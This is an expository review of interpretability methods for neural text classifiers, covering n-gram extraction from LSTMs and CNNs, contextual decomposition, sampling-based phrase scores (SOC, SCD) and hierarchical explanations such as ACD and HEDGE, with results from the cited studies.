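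But in the first layer, more than a quarter of the signals also needed an absence rule, which names a word that cancels the pattern. One signal was active when "com" followed "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appeared. When Friedman and colleagues put cancelling words in front of texts, the signals weakened, and each additional copy weakened them further. People who look only at the texts with the strongest signals are unlikely to discover such a rule, because those texts rarely contain the cancelling word. The same is true of people who look only at a list of an LSTM's highest-scoring phrases.

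The LSTM itself can represent more than a fixed list of phrases because its gates multiply. Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, approximated the update at each word as

hₜ ≈ g(wordₜ) + A(wordₜ) hₜ₋₁,

where h is the network's state, g is what the word adds by itself, and A is a matrix that transforms everything stored so far. After "not good", the state is roughly g(good) + A(good) g(not). The second term exists only if both words are there, and it would be different for "good not". Longer texts produce one such term for every n-gram that ends at the current word.

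Sun and Lu put "not" in front of 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives and computed the bigram term for each pair in LSTMs trained on SST. The term usually had the opposite sign to the adjective. The approximation behind these terms holds only when the state is small, but a network built from the terms alone reached 85.4% on SST, compared with 84.4% for the LSTM. So LSTMs do contain phrases that can be extracted, and the rule list is weak mostly because of how it uses them.

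### Convolutional filters as n-gram detectors

A convolutional network contains no memory that carries over from word to word. It applies a set of filters to every short window of text. Each word enters as an embedding, and a filter for three-word windows has three matching lists of weights, which Jacovi and colleagues call slots. The filter's score for a window is the sum of three slot scores:

score = word₁ · slot₁ + word₂ · slot₂ + word₃ · slot₃

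Each product is the sum of the word's numbers, each multiplied by the slot's matching weight. Max-pooling then keeps only the filter's highest score in the text, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. For each class, a linear layer multiplies each filter's pooled score by a weight and adds up the results. Jacovi and colleagues trained such networks on film reviews, Amazon reviews of electronics and Yelp reviews, with windows of two, three and four words.

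In this design, at most one n-gram per filter reaches the linear layer, but a list of those n-grams can mislead as an explanation because pooling always returns the highest score, even when nothing in the text fits the filter. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a favourable review of a product that "fits perfectly" and is "very well made". Six of the ten filters in their small demonstration network counted towards the negative class, and one of them returned "good protection" only because every other n-gram scored even lower on that filter.

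Jacovi and colleagues gave each filter a threshold to remove such accidents. They assigned the filter to the class for which its weight in the linear layer is largest, ran the network on many texts, and recorded the filter's pooled scores and the network's predictions. The purity of a threshold is the share of pooled scores at or above it that came from texts where the network predicted the filter's own class. If 100 pooled scores reach the threshold and 75 of them came from such texts, the purity is 0.75. They set each filter's threshold to the lowest value that reaches the required purity.

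Purity measures only a correlation. Jacovi and colleagues then tested it by changing the network, setting every pooled score below its threshold to zero and measuring accuracy again. At a purity of 0.75, this discarded about 44% of the pooled n-grams in the film-review network, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its n-grams, so it had been contributing almost nothing useful. The results on electronics reviews were similar.

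An explanation can therefore be shorter, leaving out nearly half of the n-grams without hiding anything the classifier needs. Only later user tests showed how much n-gram explanations of convolutional networks help people. The purity value of 0.75 does not suit every network. In a network with many filters, each filter matches the final prediction less often, so the same purity would discard more n-grams.

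### Several patterns in one filter

A common way to describe a filter is to list its highest-scoring n-grams and give them a label, such as "complaints about quality". Jacovi and colleagues found two reasons to distrust such labels. They first compared each filter's best n-gram in real text with the best possible one, built by choosing the highest-scoring word for each slot. For one filter in the electronics network, the best real n-gram, "poorly designed junk", scored 7.31, while the best possible one, "poorly displaying landfill", scored 10.28. On average across all filters, the best real n-grams scored 30% lower.

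Part of the gap is noise. If a word hardly ever appears in a given position beside other high-scoring words, its slot score has no effect on the training texts, so training doesn't correct it. Jacovi and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by inserting a few odd n-grams that push the filters beyond their normal range.

The rest of the gap comes partly from filters that detect more than one pattern. Jacovi and colleagues took the n-grams that passed a filter's threshold and grouped them by their slot scores. One filter from the Yelp network had two groups:

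| Group | Share of n-grams | Average slot scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensified praise | 83% | 0.75, 1.97, 2.79 | "was super intriguing", "also well worth" |
| "Go wrong" | 17% | 2.87, 2.17, 0.12 | "go wrong bringing", "go wrong when" |

In the larger group, most of the score comes from the last word, and in the smaller group, it comes from the first two words. A label based on the larger group would be wrong for one n-gram in six.

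### How a filter handles "not"

Slots also stay below their maximum because some of them serve to exclude words. Jacovi and colleagues searched for n-grams that differ by one word from a high-scoring n-gram but fall below the threshold. They call these negative n-grams. One filter from the electronics network gave the following scores:

| N-gram | Total score | From slot 1 | From slot 2 | From slot 3 |
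|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 9.50 | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 |
| 'm not pleased | 4.24 | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 |
| 'm really upset | 3.31 | 2.59 | 1.86 | −1.14 |
| is extremely useful | 9.50 | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 |
| is not useful | 2.86 | 2.30 | −3.40 | 3.96 |

"'m really upset" scores low because "upset" is not the kind of word the filter detects. In "'m not pleased", "pleased" is that kind of word and contributes its full 5.05, but "not" lowers the sum below the threshold. The second example shows that the filter excludes negated praise, which a list of top n-grams cannot show.

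A "not" in slot 2 lowers an n-gram's score by 3.40, whatever word follows it. The slot scores are simply added, so "not" and "pleased" interact only in the steps that follow. The table below uses the measured slot scores and an invented value of 5, which serves first as the score of the best n-gram elsewhere in the review and then as the filter's threshold. Masked words count as zero.

| Unmasked words | Sum of slots | After pooling with a rival n-gram at 5 | After a threshold of 5 |
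|---|---|---|---|
| 'm | 2.59 | 5 | 0 |
| 'm not | −0.81 | 5 | 0 |
| 'm … pleased | 7.64 | 7.64 | 7.64 |
| 'm not pleased | 4.24 | 5 | 0 |
| Interaction of "not" and "pleased" | 0 | −2.64 | −7.64 |

Pooling produces an interaction between "not" and "pleased" because "pleased" raises the result only if its n-gram outscores the rival n-gram, and adding "not" prevents that. The size of the interaction therefore depends on the rest of the review. If the rival scored 8, "'m … pleased" would also score below it, and the interaction would be zero.

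Adding word scores can cancel praise, but a filter that detects praise has the same trouble with "not bad" as a linear classifier of single words. Sun, Li and Lu (2023), in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, found this problem in trained networks, where putting "not" before a negative adjective in SST phrases made the score more negative. They showed this mainly on a simple attention network and report similar patterns for a convolutional one. Their mathematical analysis of very wide networks suggests that a convolutional network mainly learns how often each word occurs with each label, then adds up the contributions of the words in a window.

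The convolutional network that Sun and colleagues studied sums over all its windows instead of max-pooling, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the networks of Jacovi and colleagues. With a threshold of 5, a network could devote a separate filter to "not bad" in which each word scores 3, so that only the two together exceed the threshold. But it would then need such a filter for every kind of phrase that "not" reverses, much as a linear classifier needs a separate coefficient for each one.

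### "Go wrong" and the edge of the window

The Yelp filter has a "go wrong" group even though the filter counts towards the positive class. Jacovi and colleagues explain that Yelp reviewers use the words overwhelmingly in phrases such as "can't go wrong" and "won't go wrong". The network has learned to treat "go wrong" as positive and usually doesn't need the negation.

The window "go wrong when" and its slot scores (3.97, 4.12 and −0.40) give the reader no sign of a negation. The classifier can't detect one from this window either, so it gives the window the same score, 7.69, in "things go wrong when the restaurant is busy" as in "you can't go wrong when you order the fish". Showing "go wrong" as positive is faithful to the classifier and exposes this weakness, which a more plausible explanation, such as "can't go wrong", would have concealed. A wider window would catch this phrase, but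 it could still miss a negation further away.

Another remedy is to give the filters embeddings that already reflect each token's context. In *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024) trained filters on BERT embeddings to predict which of 28,386 posts about COVID from the Chinese social network Weibo would be blocked by a Baidu content-review tool. The tool reports the blacklisted phrases it finds, so the researchers could check the extracted phrases against the true reasons for blocking.

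The network was right on 87% of the test posts. The top phrases of its filters pointed to five of the most common blacklisted phrases, including "Wuhan virus" and "Provincial party secretary". Logistic regression on n-grams found three. The blacklist matches exact phrases, so this test favours phrase detectors.

Ayers and colleagues also applied the method to complaints about financial companies, where nobody knew the true reasons for a timely response. Some of the patterns they inferred were grammatical, such as the use of contractions. The network was right 76% of the time, but about 75% of the complaints in the sample had received a timely response, so always guessing "timely" would have done nearly as well. The patterns are best treated as ideas for experiments, as Ayers and colleagues recommend.

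Contextual embeddings solve the classifier's problem but make the extracted phrases harder to interpret. With fixed embeddings, a filter's score depends only on the three words in its window, all of which the reader can see. With BERT's embeddings, a "can't" outside the window can change the score of "go wrong" without appearing in the extracted phrase. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that a person reading the whole text may supply different context from what BERT encoded.

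## Contextual decomposition: scoring a phrase inside a network

Words outside a phrase can change how a neural network responds to it, so a phrase's score may include effects of the surrounding text. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced for LSTMs in *Beyond Word Importance*, is an attempt to separate those effects from the phrase's own contribution. The analyst chooses a phrase, runs the network on the complete text and divides every intermediate result into a part that comes only from the phrase and a remainder. The phrase's part of the final result is its score. Unlike masking, this method never requires the classifier to process a text with missing words.

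### Dividing the network's state

The state of an LSTM after word t is a list of numbers, hₜ, which the network computes from its memory, cₜ. Contextual decomposition writes the state as

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ.

Here βₜ is the phrase's part. The remainder, γₜ, contains the effects of the other words and every joint effect of the phrase and the other words. A class score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state, so it divides in the same way:

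class score = w · β_T + w · γ_T

The phrase score is w · β_T. Both β and γ start at zero, and the method updates them with each word. Additions are easy to split, because a word inside the phrase adds to β and any other word adds to γ. But the network also passes sums through functions such as tanh and multiplies numbers that each depend on several words.

Suppose the phrase and the other words each contribute 1 to a sum, and tanh turns the total of 2 into 0.96. If the phrase comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 0.76. If it comes second, it raises the output from 0.76 to 0.96. Contextual decomposition averages the two increases, which gives the phrase 0.48:

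phrase's share = ½ [tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)]

This is a Shapley value in which the players are the inputs to tanh instead of the words of the text.

A gate has up to four inputs: the current word, the two parts of the previous state, and a constant called the bias. These can arrive in 24 orders, or six if the bias always comes first. Murdoch, Liu and Yu got better results with the bias first. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) argue in *Analysing Neural Language Models* that this gives the bias too large a share, and they average over all 24 orders instead. The change altered their figures but not their main conclusions.

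### Products of the phrase and its surroundings

When a word arrives, the new information that enters the memory is the product of an input gate and a candidate value. Each of these now has a part from the phrase and a part from the other words, so multiplying them gives four products. With invented numbers:

| | Candidate, from the phrase (0.8) | Candidate, from other words (−0.2) |
|---|---|---|
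| Gate, from the phrase (0.5) | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Gate, from other words (0.3) | 0.24 | −0.06 |

The four products add up to 0.48. Contextual decomposition gives the phrase only the 0.40 product, because both factors of that product come from the phrase. The other three products go to the remainder. The bias doesn't belong to any word, so the product of a phrase part and a bias counts towards the phrase, while the product of two biases goes to the remainder.

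The forget gate follows the same rule. In the earlier "great but dull" example, "great" put 1 into the memory and the gate fell to 0.1 when "but" arrived. Suppose the bias contributes 0.9 to that gate and "but" contributes −0.8. The scores after the second word are then:

| Chosen phrase | Phrase's part of the memory |
|---|---|
| great | 0.9 |
| but | 0 |
| great but | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |

The −0.8 is a product of "but" and "great", so it is included in the score of the two words together but not in the score of either word alone. It equals the phrase's score minus the scores of the two words: 0.1 − 0.9 − 0 = −0.8. Murdoch and Szlam's older method could not show this effect separately.

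The interaction of a negation with its object has the same form:

interaction = score("not good") − score("not") − score("good")

This is the earlier interaction formula without the empty-text term, which is unnecessary because each score is already a contribution rather than an output.

The rule for assigning products to the phrase or the remainder is a choice. Jumelet and colleagues count 15 products in each memory update, and the original method assigns five of them to the phrase. They studied a language model that predicts the next word, in sentences such as "The boys near the car greet". The subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, but when the model needs that information depends on the words in between. Assigning every product that involves those words to the remainder therefore discards information from the subject. Their version also credits a phrase with its own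 information after later words have acted on the gates.

In the example, that version would give "great" 0.1 instead of 0.9. The higher number is what "great" would have contributed without "but", and the lower one is how much of its contribution remained. A reader needs to know which one a heat map shows.

### Experiments on film and Yelp reviews

Murdoch, Liu and Yu compared their method with four others. Leave-one-out masks part of the text. The gradient method multiplies each word's embedding by the output's sensitivity to small changes in that embedding. Integrated gradients adds up these sensitivities along a path from a neutral text, here a string of full stops, to the real text. The fourth method is Murdoch and Szlam's cell decomposition. For all but leave-one-out, the score of a phrase was the sum of its word scores.

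| Method | Correlation with linear weights, SST | Correlation with linear weights, Yelp | Separation of opposing phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

The correlations are between each word's score in the LSTM and its coefficient in a logistic regression trained on the same kind of reviews. Contextual decomposition had the highest correlation on SST, slightly above integrated gradients, but on Yelp its correlation was lower than cell decomposition's. The Yelp figures come from a random sample of sentences of at most 40 words, and integrated gradients produced unusable numbers for about 6% of them.

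The last column concerns mixed reviews. Murdoch, Liu and Yu searched SST for reviews in which a phrase labeled the opposite of the whole review took up between one third and two thirds of the text. One negative review begins by saying that the actress Robin Tunney is easy to love and ends by complaining about her choice of films. For each method, they compared the scores of the positive phrases with those of the negative ones.

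The separation statistic, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, is measured at the cut-off that best divides the two groups. A value of 0.74 means that the share of negative phrases scoring below this cut-off is 74 percentage points higher than the share of positive phrases scoring below it. Cell decomposition has a value of zero because it tended to give negative phrases higher scores than positive ones.

Shorter phrases gave a similar result. In Yelp reviews, Murdoch, Liu and Yu used a logistic regression on n-grams to find strongly positive or negative phrases of up to five words that contained a part with the opposite sentiment. Contextual decomposition separated the scores of the positive parts from those of the negative parts, while the other methods gave both nearly identical distributions. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

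Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases in the SST test, but as with "favorite" earlier, these scores are not necessarily mistakes. Methods that divide the whole output among the words have to include the effect of a word such as "but" in the words' scores, and some of it goes to the praise. Contextual decomposition puts that effect in the remainder.

### The negation test

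To study negation, Murdoch, Liu and Yu used the grammatical trees that accompany SST sentences. They searched the training set for phrases of fewer than ten words in which one branch had a negation among its first two words and the other had a positive or negative label. Their list of negations included "not", "never", "nobody" and "lacks". They then subtracted the scores of the negation and the negated phrase from the score of the whole phrase.

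Phrases such as "isn't a bad film" mostly had positive interactions, and phrases such as "isn't very interesting" mostly had negative ones. Both groups lay at the outer edges of the distribution of interactions for short phrases in general. Leave-one-out also found some of these interactions, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero. The LSTM therefore seems to have learned more about negation than a fixed negative weight for "not", which single-word scores could not show. The paper shows these results as distributions and gives no error rate.

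The phrase's part of the final state is a vector, so it can also serve as an embedding of the phrase. Murdoch, Liu and Yu averaged these vectors over the data and looked for similar ones. The interaction in "not bad" was close to those in "never dull" and "never fails", and the interaction in "not entertaining" was close to those in "not funny" and "not engaging". The network apparently treats different negated words in similar ways.

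### Agreement with people and linear models

Nearly all of these tests compare the scores with a linear classifier or with human labels, and neither comparison can establish faithfulness. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, call the comparison with linear weights "not adequate" because a classifier of single words ignores the word order and context that an LSTM can use. They add that n-gram weights and labelled phrases can also mislead, since both ignore the rest of the sentence.

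The SST labels ignore context by design. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues showed annotators ten unrelated, randomly chosen phrases at a time and asked them to rate each one on a sliding scale. Three people rated each phrase. A sample task includes "No worse", with nothing to indicate what was being compared. These ratings favour methods that score a phrase as if it stood alone. A method that correctly reported that some praise had no effect in a particular review would score worse.

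The network may also work differently from people. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the "used to be my favorite" heat map as an example of mistaking an explanation's agreement with people for faithfulness to the model. Ju, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model's answer stayed the same in 64% of cases. An explanation that highlighted the question would have looked sensible to people but often misdescribed the model.

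Scores can be checked against a known answer if the task is simple enough. Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence, so each number's correct contribution was its own value. Contextual decomposition recovered the two numbers almost perfectly and gave the other inputs scores near zero, but leave-one-out and two other methods did equally well. Addition involves no interactions between the numbers, so success on this task is weak evidence that contextual decomposition scores negation correctly.

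There is also evidence from grammar. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, applied contextual decomposition to a language model and measured how strongly two words interacted relative to the size of their joint contribution. Grammatically close words generally interacted more than other words the same distance apart in the sentence. The calculation used no sentiment labels, so the interactions do reflect some structure inside the network. But the measure relies on the same flawed division of credit between the phrase and its surroundings.

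### The phrase score still depends on other words

The aim of contextual decomposition is a score due solely to the phrase. Jin and colleagues showed that its formula does not achieve this. Half of the phrase's share of tanh is

½ [tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)],

and γ comes from the words outside the phrase. The table keeps the phrase's input at 1 and changes only the input from the other words.

| Input from other words (γ) | Increase if the phrase comes first | Increase if it comes second | Phrase's share |
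|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The same phrase can thus receive half the credit in another sentence, even if the network responds to it the same way up to that point. Murdoch, Liu and Yu left the output gate undivided because dividing it did not improve their results. This adds to the problem, because the phrase's part is then multiplied by a number that depends on the whole text.

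Checking that the two parts add up to the network's output does not reveal the flaw. Saphra and Lopez found an average error below 0.00001 in that sum, but they note that changing the words outside the phrase might still change the part assigned to the phrase.

This matters for interactions because if the score of "good" already includes some influence from "not", subtracting it from the score of "not good" no longer isolates the joint effect. Jin and colleagues therefore require context independence, which means that a phrase should have the same score in every text that contains it. They also require that a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its word scores, since otherwise there would be no interactions to find.

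### Replacing the neighbouring words

To get such a score, Jin and colleagues measure a phrase in many contexts and take the average. In "The film is very interesting", the importance of "very" depends on the words beside it. A language model can suggest other neighbours, producing texts such as "The film was very slow". Their simpler algorithm, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), works as follows:

1. A language model trained on the classifier's training texts generates new words for the N positions around the phrase.
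2. The classifier scores the new text with the phrase in place and again with padding tokens, which stand for blank space, instead of the phrase.
3. The program records the difference and repeats the process for K sets of neighbours.
4. The phrase score is the average of the K differences.

The experiments used N = 10 and K = 20. Suppose SOC scores "good" with the first "not good" classifier, and "not" comes before it in 4 of the 20 samples. "Good" lowers the score by 1 in those samples and, if no other neighbour interacts with it, raises the score by 2 in the remaining 16. Its average effect is (4 × (−1) + 16 × 2) / 20 = 1.4. Masking "good" in the original text gives an effect of −1.

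The other algorithm, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD), uses the sampled neighbours inside the network. Wherever the network applies a function such as tanh, SCD replaces the original formula with

average over samples of [tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)].

If the samples give γ the values −1, 0, 1 and 3 equally often, a phrase with an input of 1 always receives 0.43. SCD treats multiplication in the same way, so the phrase receives its products with the sampled neighbours, whereas contextual decomposition assigns those products to the remainder.

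Neither algorithm makes a score fully independent of context. Words more than N positions away stay fixed, and they influence which neighbours the language model proposes. Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Extend and Explain* that a good language model tends to propose neighbours similar to the original ones. Sampling therefore changes the context less when the model predicts the text better.

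### Results on LSTMs and BERT

Jin and colleagues tested both algorithms on an LSTM and on BERT, which had 82% and 92% accuracy on SST, respectively. The table shows how closely word scores matched a linear classifier's weights and how closely phrase scores matched the human ratings. GradSHAP combines integrated gradients with Shapley values.

| Correlation on SST | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
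|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Phrase given to the classifier alone | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| GradSHAP | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Average over training texts | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On BERT, SOC agreed with the human phrase ratings more than twice as closely as contextual decomposition did. On the LSTM the gain was smaller, and running the classifier on the phrase alone worked equally well. However, that simpler method can fail. Jin and colleagues trained another LSTM with reversed labels for isolated words, which left its accuracy on normal texts unchanged. The simpler method's correlation for words fell to −0.38, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60. Sampling the neighbouring words keeps the input closer to the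 text the classifier was trained on.

Averaging the effect of a phrase over the training texts that contain it gave the highest correlation for words on the LSTM, and for both networks on Yelp. This is unsurprising because a linear classifier's weights are the same in every text, so averages resemble them more than scores for single sentences do. The approach did poorly on phrases because most long phrases never recur.

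To see how much of SOC's lead averaging alone explains, Jin and colleagues also averaged every method's scores over the test set before comparing them. For words in the LSTM, SOC's lead over contextual decomposition shrank from 0.10 to 0.05. On BERT it shrank from 0.39 to 0.26, so most of it remained. However, the comparison still measured each method by its agreement with a linear classifier.

Researchers continued to use contextual decomposition on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, despite the poor results on BERT. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adds rules for attention layers, but uses them to find which components of a network perform a task. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) applies this version to language models and takes as its part of interest the difference between a component's activity on a particular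 text and its average activity, instead of a phrase.

### The cost of sampling

With 20 samples, SOC takes 40 classifier runs per phrase. A 20-word sentence has 210 spans, so scoring all of them takes 8,400 runs, plus the work of generating the neighbours. That is feasible for a film review, but the amount of computation rises quickly with length.

Stremmel and colleagues applied SOC to a classifier that predicted diagnoses from hospital discharge summaries, typically 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. They scored blocks of ten tokens and sampled 100 contexts for each. SOC took an average of 17.81 hours per summary. Their own method, which masks a random tenth of the blocks at once and compares the predictions with and without each block, took 0.89 hours. By their estimate, scoring every pair of blocks in a text of 1,000 tokens would require 100 million classifier runs with SOC and 10,000 with random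 masking.

Two clinicians then judged whether each block was informative for the diagnosis, without knowing which method had chosen it. Of 400 blocks per method, they accepted 41 and 45 from SOC, 72 and 75 from random masking, and 7 and 10 from a random choice. SOC found relevant text, but its extra computation brought no advantage over random masking here. The clinicians judged plausibility, so the comparison doesn't show which method described the classifier better.

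Long texts also weaken the scores. If strong evidence for a diagnosis appears outside the sampled window, masking the phrase may hardly change the prediction. In such cases, Jin and colleagues suggest replacing the masking step with Shapley values, which would require more classifier runs.

### Average effects and single sentences

Averaging a score over contexts is useful for studying a classifier's general behavior because the result doesn't depend on one unusual sentence. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) uses SOC to examine how BERT classifiers respond to the names of social groups. If such a name raises the hate-speech score across many contexts, the classifier is likely to flag harmless posts that mention the group.

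SOC's score is an average, so it can hide an exception in a single review. It gives "good" a score of 1.4 even in "not good". A heat map can still show the reversal if it also displays the negative score of "not good". But the 1.4 describes other sentences, most of which the language model generated. The score would also change if the language model generated "not" more often, even if the classifier stayed the same. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence turns the explanation of a single prediction into a global explanation of the model's average behaviour.

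Deletion tests measure the effect of removing words from the actual text, and SOC does not clearly outperform other methods on them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of words from Rotten Tomatoes reviews and measured how far BERT's probability for the predicted class fell. The average drop was 0.110 for SOC and between 0.090 and 0.135 for five other existing methods. It was 0.328 for their own method, but that method scores words largely by the effect of removing them, which is close to what the test measures.

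## Phrase trees: from words to the whole sentence

Even with a method that can score any phrase, we still have to choose which phrases to show. A 20-word sentence has 210 spans of consecutive words, and many are fragments such as "of the". A phrase tree shows only some of them, with single words at the bottom, longer phrases above them, and the whole sentence at the top, each with its own score. If each step joins two groups, 20 words need 19 joins, so the reader sees 39 scores instead of 210. The reader can also follow a positive word up the tree to find where it becomes part of a negative phrase.

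### Building upwards from words

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, build the tree from the bottom. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), takes its phrase scores from contextual decomposition and works as follows:

1. The program scores every word and puts the words in a queue, with the highest score first.
2. It moves the first group in the queue into the tree, together with any others that rank nearly as high. A fixed setting decides how near they have to be.
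3. It extends each group it has just moved by one neighbouring word, on the left or the right.
4. It puts the extended groups in the queue, ranked by their gain, which is the score of the extended group minus the score of the original one. It then returns to step 2, and stops when the tree contains every word.

Singh, Murdoch and Yu illustrate the method with "not very good". The scores below are invented. For simplicity, the program moves one group at a time and ranks scores by absolute value.

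| Step | Queue | Moved into the tree | Score in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good (2), not (−0.5), very (0.2) | good | 2 |
| 2 | very good (gain 3 − 2 = 1), not (−0.5), very (0.2) | very good | 3 |
| 3 | not very good (gain −2 − 3 = −5), not (−0.5), very (0.2) | not very good | −2 |

The finished tree shows that "very" strengthens "good" and that "not" then reverses the whole phrase.

A gain includes the new word's own score as well as its interaction with the phrase. Of the −5 in the last step, −0.5 is the score of "not" alone and −4.5 is the interaction. A word with a strong score can therefore join a phrase early even if the two don't interact. ACD also inherits the main flaw of contextual decomposition, which is that a phrase's score still depends on the words around it. However, the same procedure would work with any other way of scoring phrases.

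### Two phrases scored correctly and joined wrongly

ACD can help locate an error. An LSTM trained on SST labeled one negative review as positive. The tree correctly gave a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The mistake appeared only when the two phrases were combined, which produced a positive score. A list of word scores would not have shown that the LSTM scored each half of the sentence correctly.

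Singh, Murdoch and Yu conclude that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between the two phrases. They may be right, but the total can be positive without an interaction. If the praise scored 3 and the criticism −2, the total would be 1 with no interaction. The LSTM's error would then be adding the two scores when the criticism should have overruled the praise. A reader cannot distinguish these cases from the colours of a tree and would need the numbers.

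### The user study

Singh, Murdoch and Yu tested ACD in a survey of eleven graduate students at their university, all of whom had taken a class in machine learning. They compared ACD with three methods that do not build trees: contextual decomposition, integrated gradients and masking. The survey covered film reviews from SST, handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from ImageNet.

In the first task, students picked the more accurate of two classifiers. For SST, one was an LSTM with 85.8% accuracy. The other was the same LSTM after the researchers randomly shuffled a quarter of its weights, which lowered its accuracy to 79.8%. Each question showed two reviews of 5 to 20 words, with explanations from both classifiers. Each classifier was right about one of the reviews, so students could not just choose the one with the correct answer. Every student answered three questions for each method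 and dataset, 36 in all.

On text, students beat random guessing only when they used ACD or contextual decomposition. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and masking was statistically significant, but its lead over contextual decomposition was not. The study is therefore clearer evidence for the scores ACD uses than for arranging them in a tree.

The results for images were different. All four methods did about equally well on the digits. On photographs, where the shuffling had reduced accuracy from 42.8% to 32.3%, students beat random guessing only with ACD. ACD's leads over the other methods had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

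In the second task, students saw four explanations of the same prediction, one from each method, and ranked them by how much each one increased their trust in the classifier. They did this for three predictions per dataset. ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method on SST and on photographs. Its average rank on photographs was 3.5, where 4 is best. On digits, only its lead over masking was significant.

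The samples are small. On text, eleven students answered three questions each, giving 33 answers per method, all about the same three pairs of reviews. The trust task used only correct predictions by the better classifier, so extra trust was justified. We don't know whether a tree would also make people trust a wrong prediction, which is a more important question because the explanation looks so much like ordinary reading.

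### Cutting downwards from the sentence

HEDGE, which Hanjie Chen, Guangtao Zheng and Yangfeng Ji introduced in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, builds the tree from the top. It starts with the whole text and cuts it in two where the interaction between the parts is weakest. It then compares all possible cuts inside both parts, makes the one where the interaction is weakest, and continues until only single words remain. In the review "a waste of good performance", HEDGE produced the phrase "waste of good", which had the highest score in the tree. The phrase shows a reader why "good" did not make the prediction positive.

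To measure how strongly two neighbouring spans a and b interact, HEDGE uses the Shapley interaction index:

index(a, b) = sum over all S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × I(a, b in context S)

M is the number of spans in the text, including a and b. S is any set of the other spans, |S| is the number of spans in it, and 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The last factor is the interaction from the first section, measured with the spans in S unmasked and all the others masked. Applying the weights is the same as averaging the interaction over all sets S of the same size, then averaging the results over the sizes.

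Suppose a text has three spans, "not", "good" and one other, and the interaction of "not" and "good" is −3 with the third span masked and −1 with it unmasked. Each value has a weight of ½, so the index is −2. With 20 spans, there are 18 besides "not" and "good", which give 262,144 possible sets S. Each set requires four classifier runs, so a single cut would take more than a million runs. Every additional span doubles that number.

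HEDGE avoids this by considering only m neighbouring spans as context. The experiments used m = 2, which leaves four sets and 16 runs per cut. More distant spans stay masked during the measurement, so a "but" ten words away does not affect where HEDGE cuts.

As written, HEDGE's rule for choosing a cut selects the lowest interaction index, not the one closest to zero. Two spans that repeat the same criticism often have a negative interaction, because the second adds little to the first. Oddly, HEDGE would separate them before two spans that have no effect on each other.

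After each cut, HEDGE scores each new span by running the classifier on that span alone. The score is the output for the predicted class minus the highest output for any other class. A span that gets a probability of 0.9 for the predicted class and 0.1 for the other class scores 0.8.

### HEDGE's tests

Chen, Zheng and Ji applied the deletion test to three kinds of classifier. The table shows how much the probability of the predicted class fell after they deleted the top-scoring 20% of words. LIME, one of the methods they compared, fits a linear function to the classifier's outputs for many randomly masked copies of the text. The IMDB figures come from 2,000 reviews.

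| Average drop in probability | SST, LSTM | SST, CNN | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
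| Contextual decomposition | 0.384 | – | – | 0.495 | – | – |

HEDGE came first in every column, though on SST its lead was at most 0.015. Sampled Shapley values came close but took 200 times as much computation. When Chen, Zheng and Ji deleted fewer words, the method that removes one word at a time sometimes did better than HEDGE.

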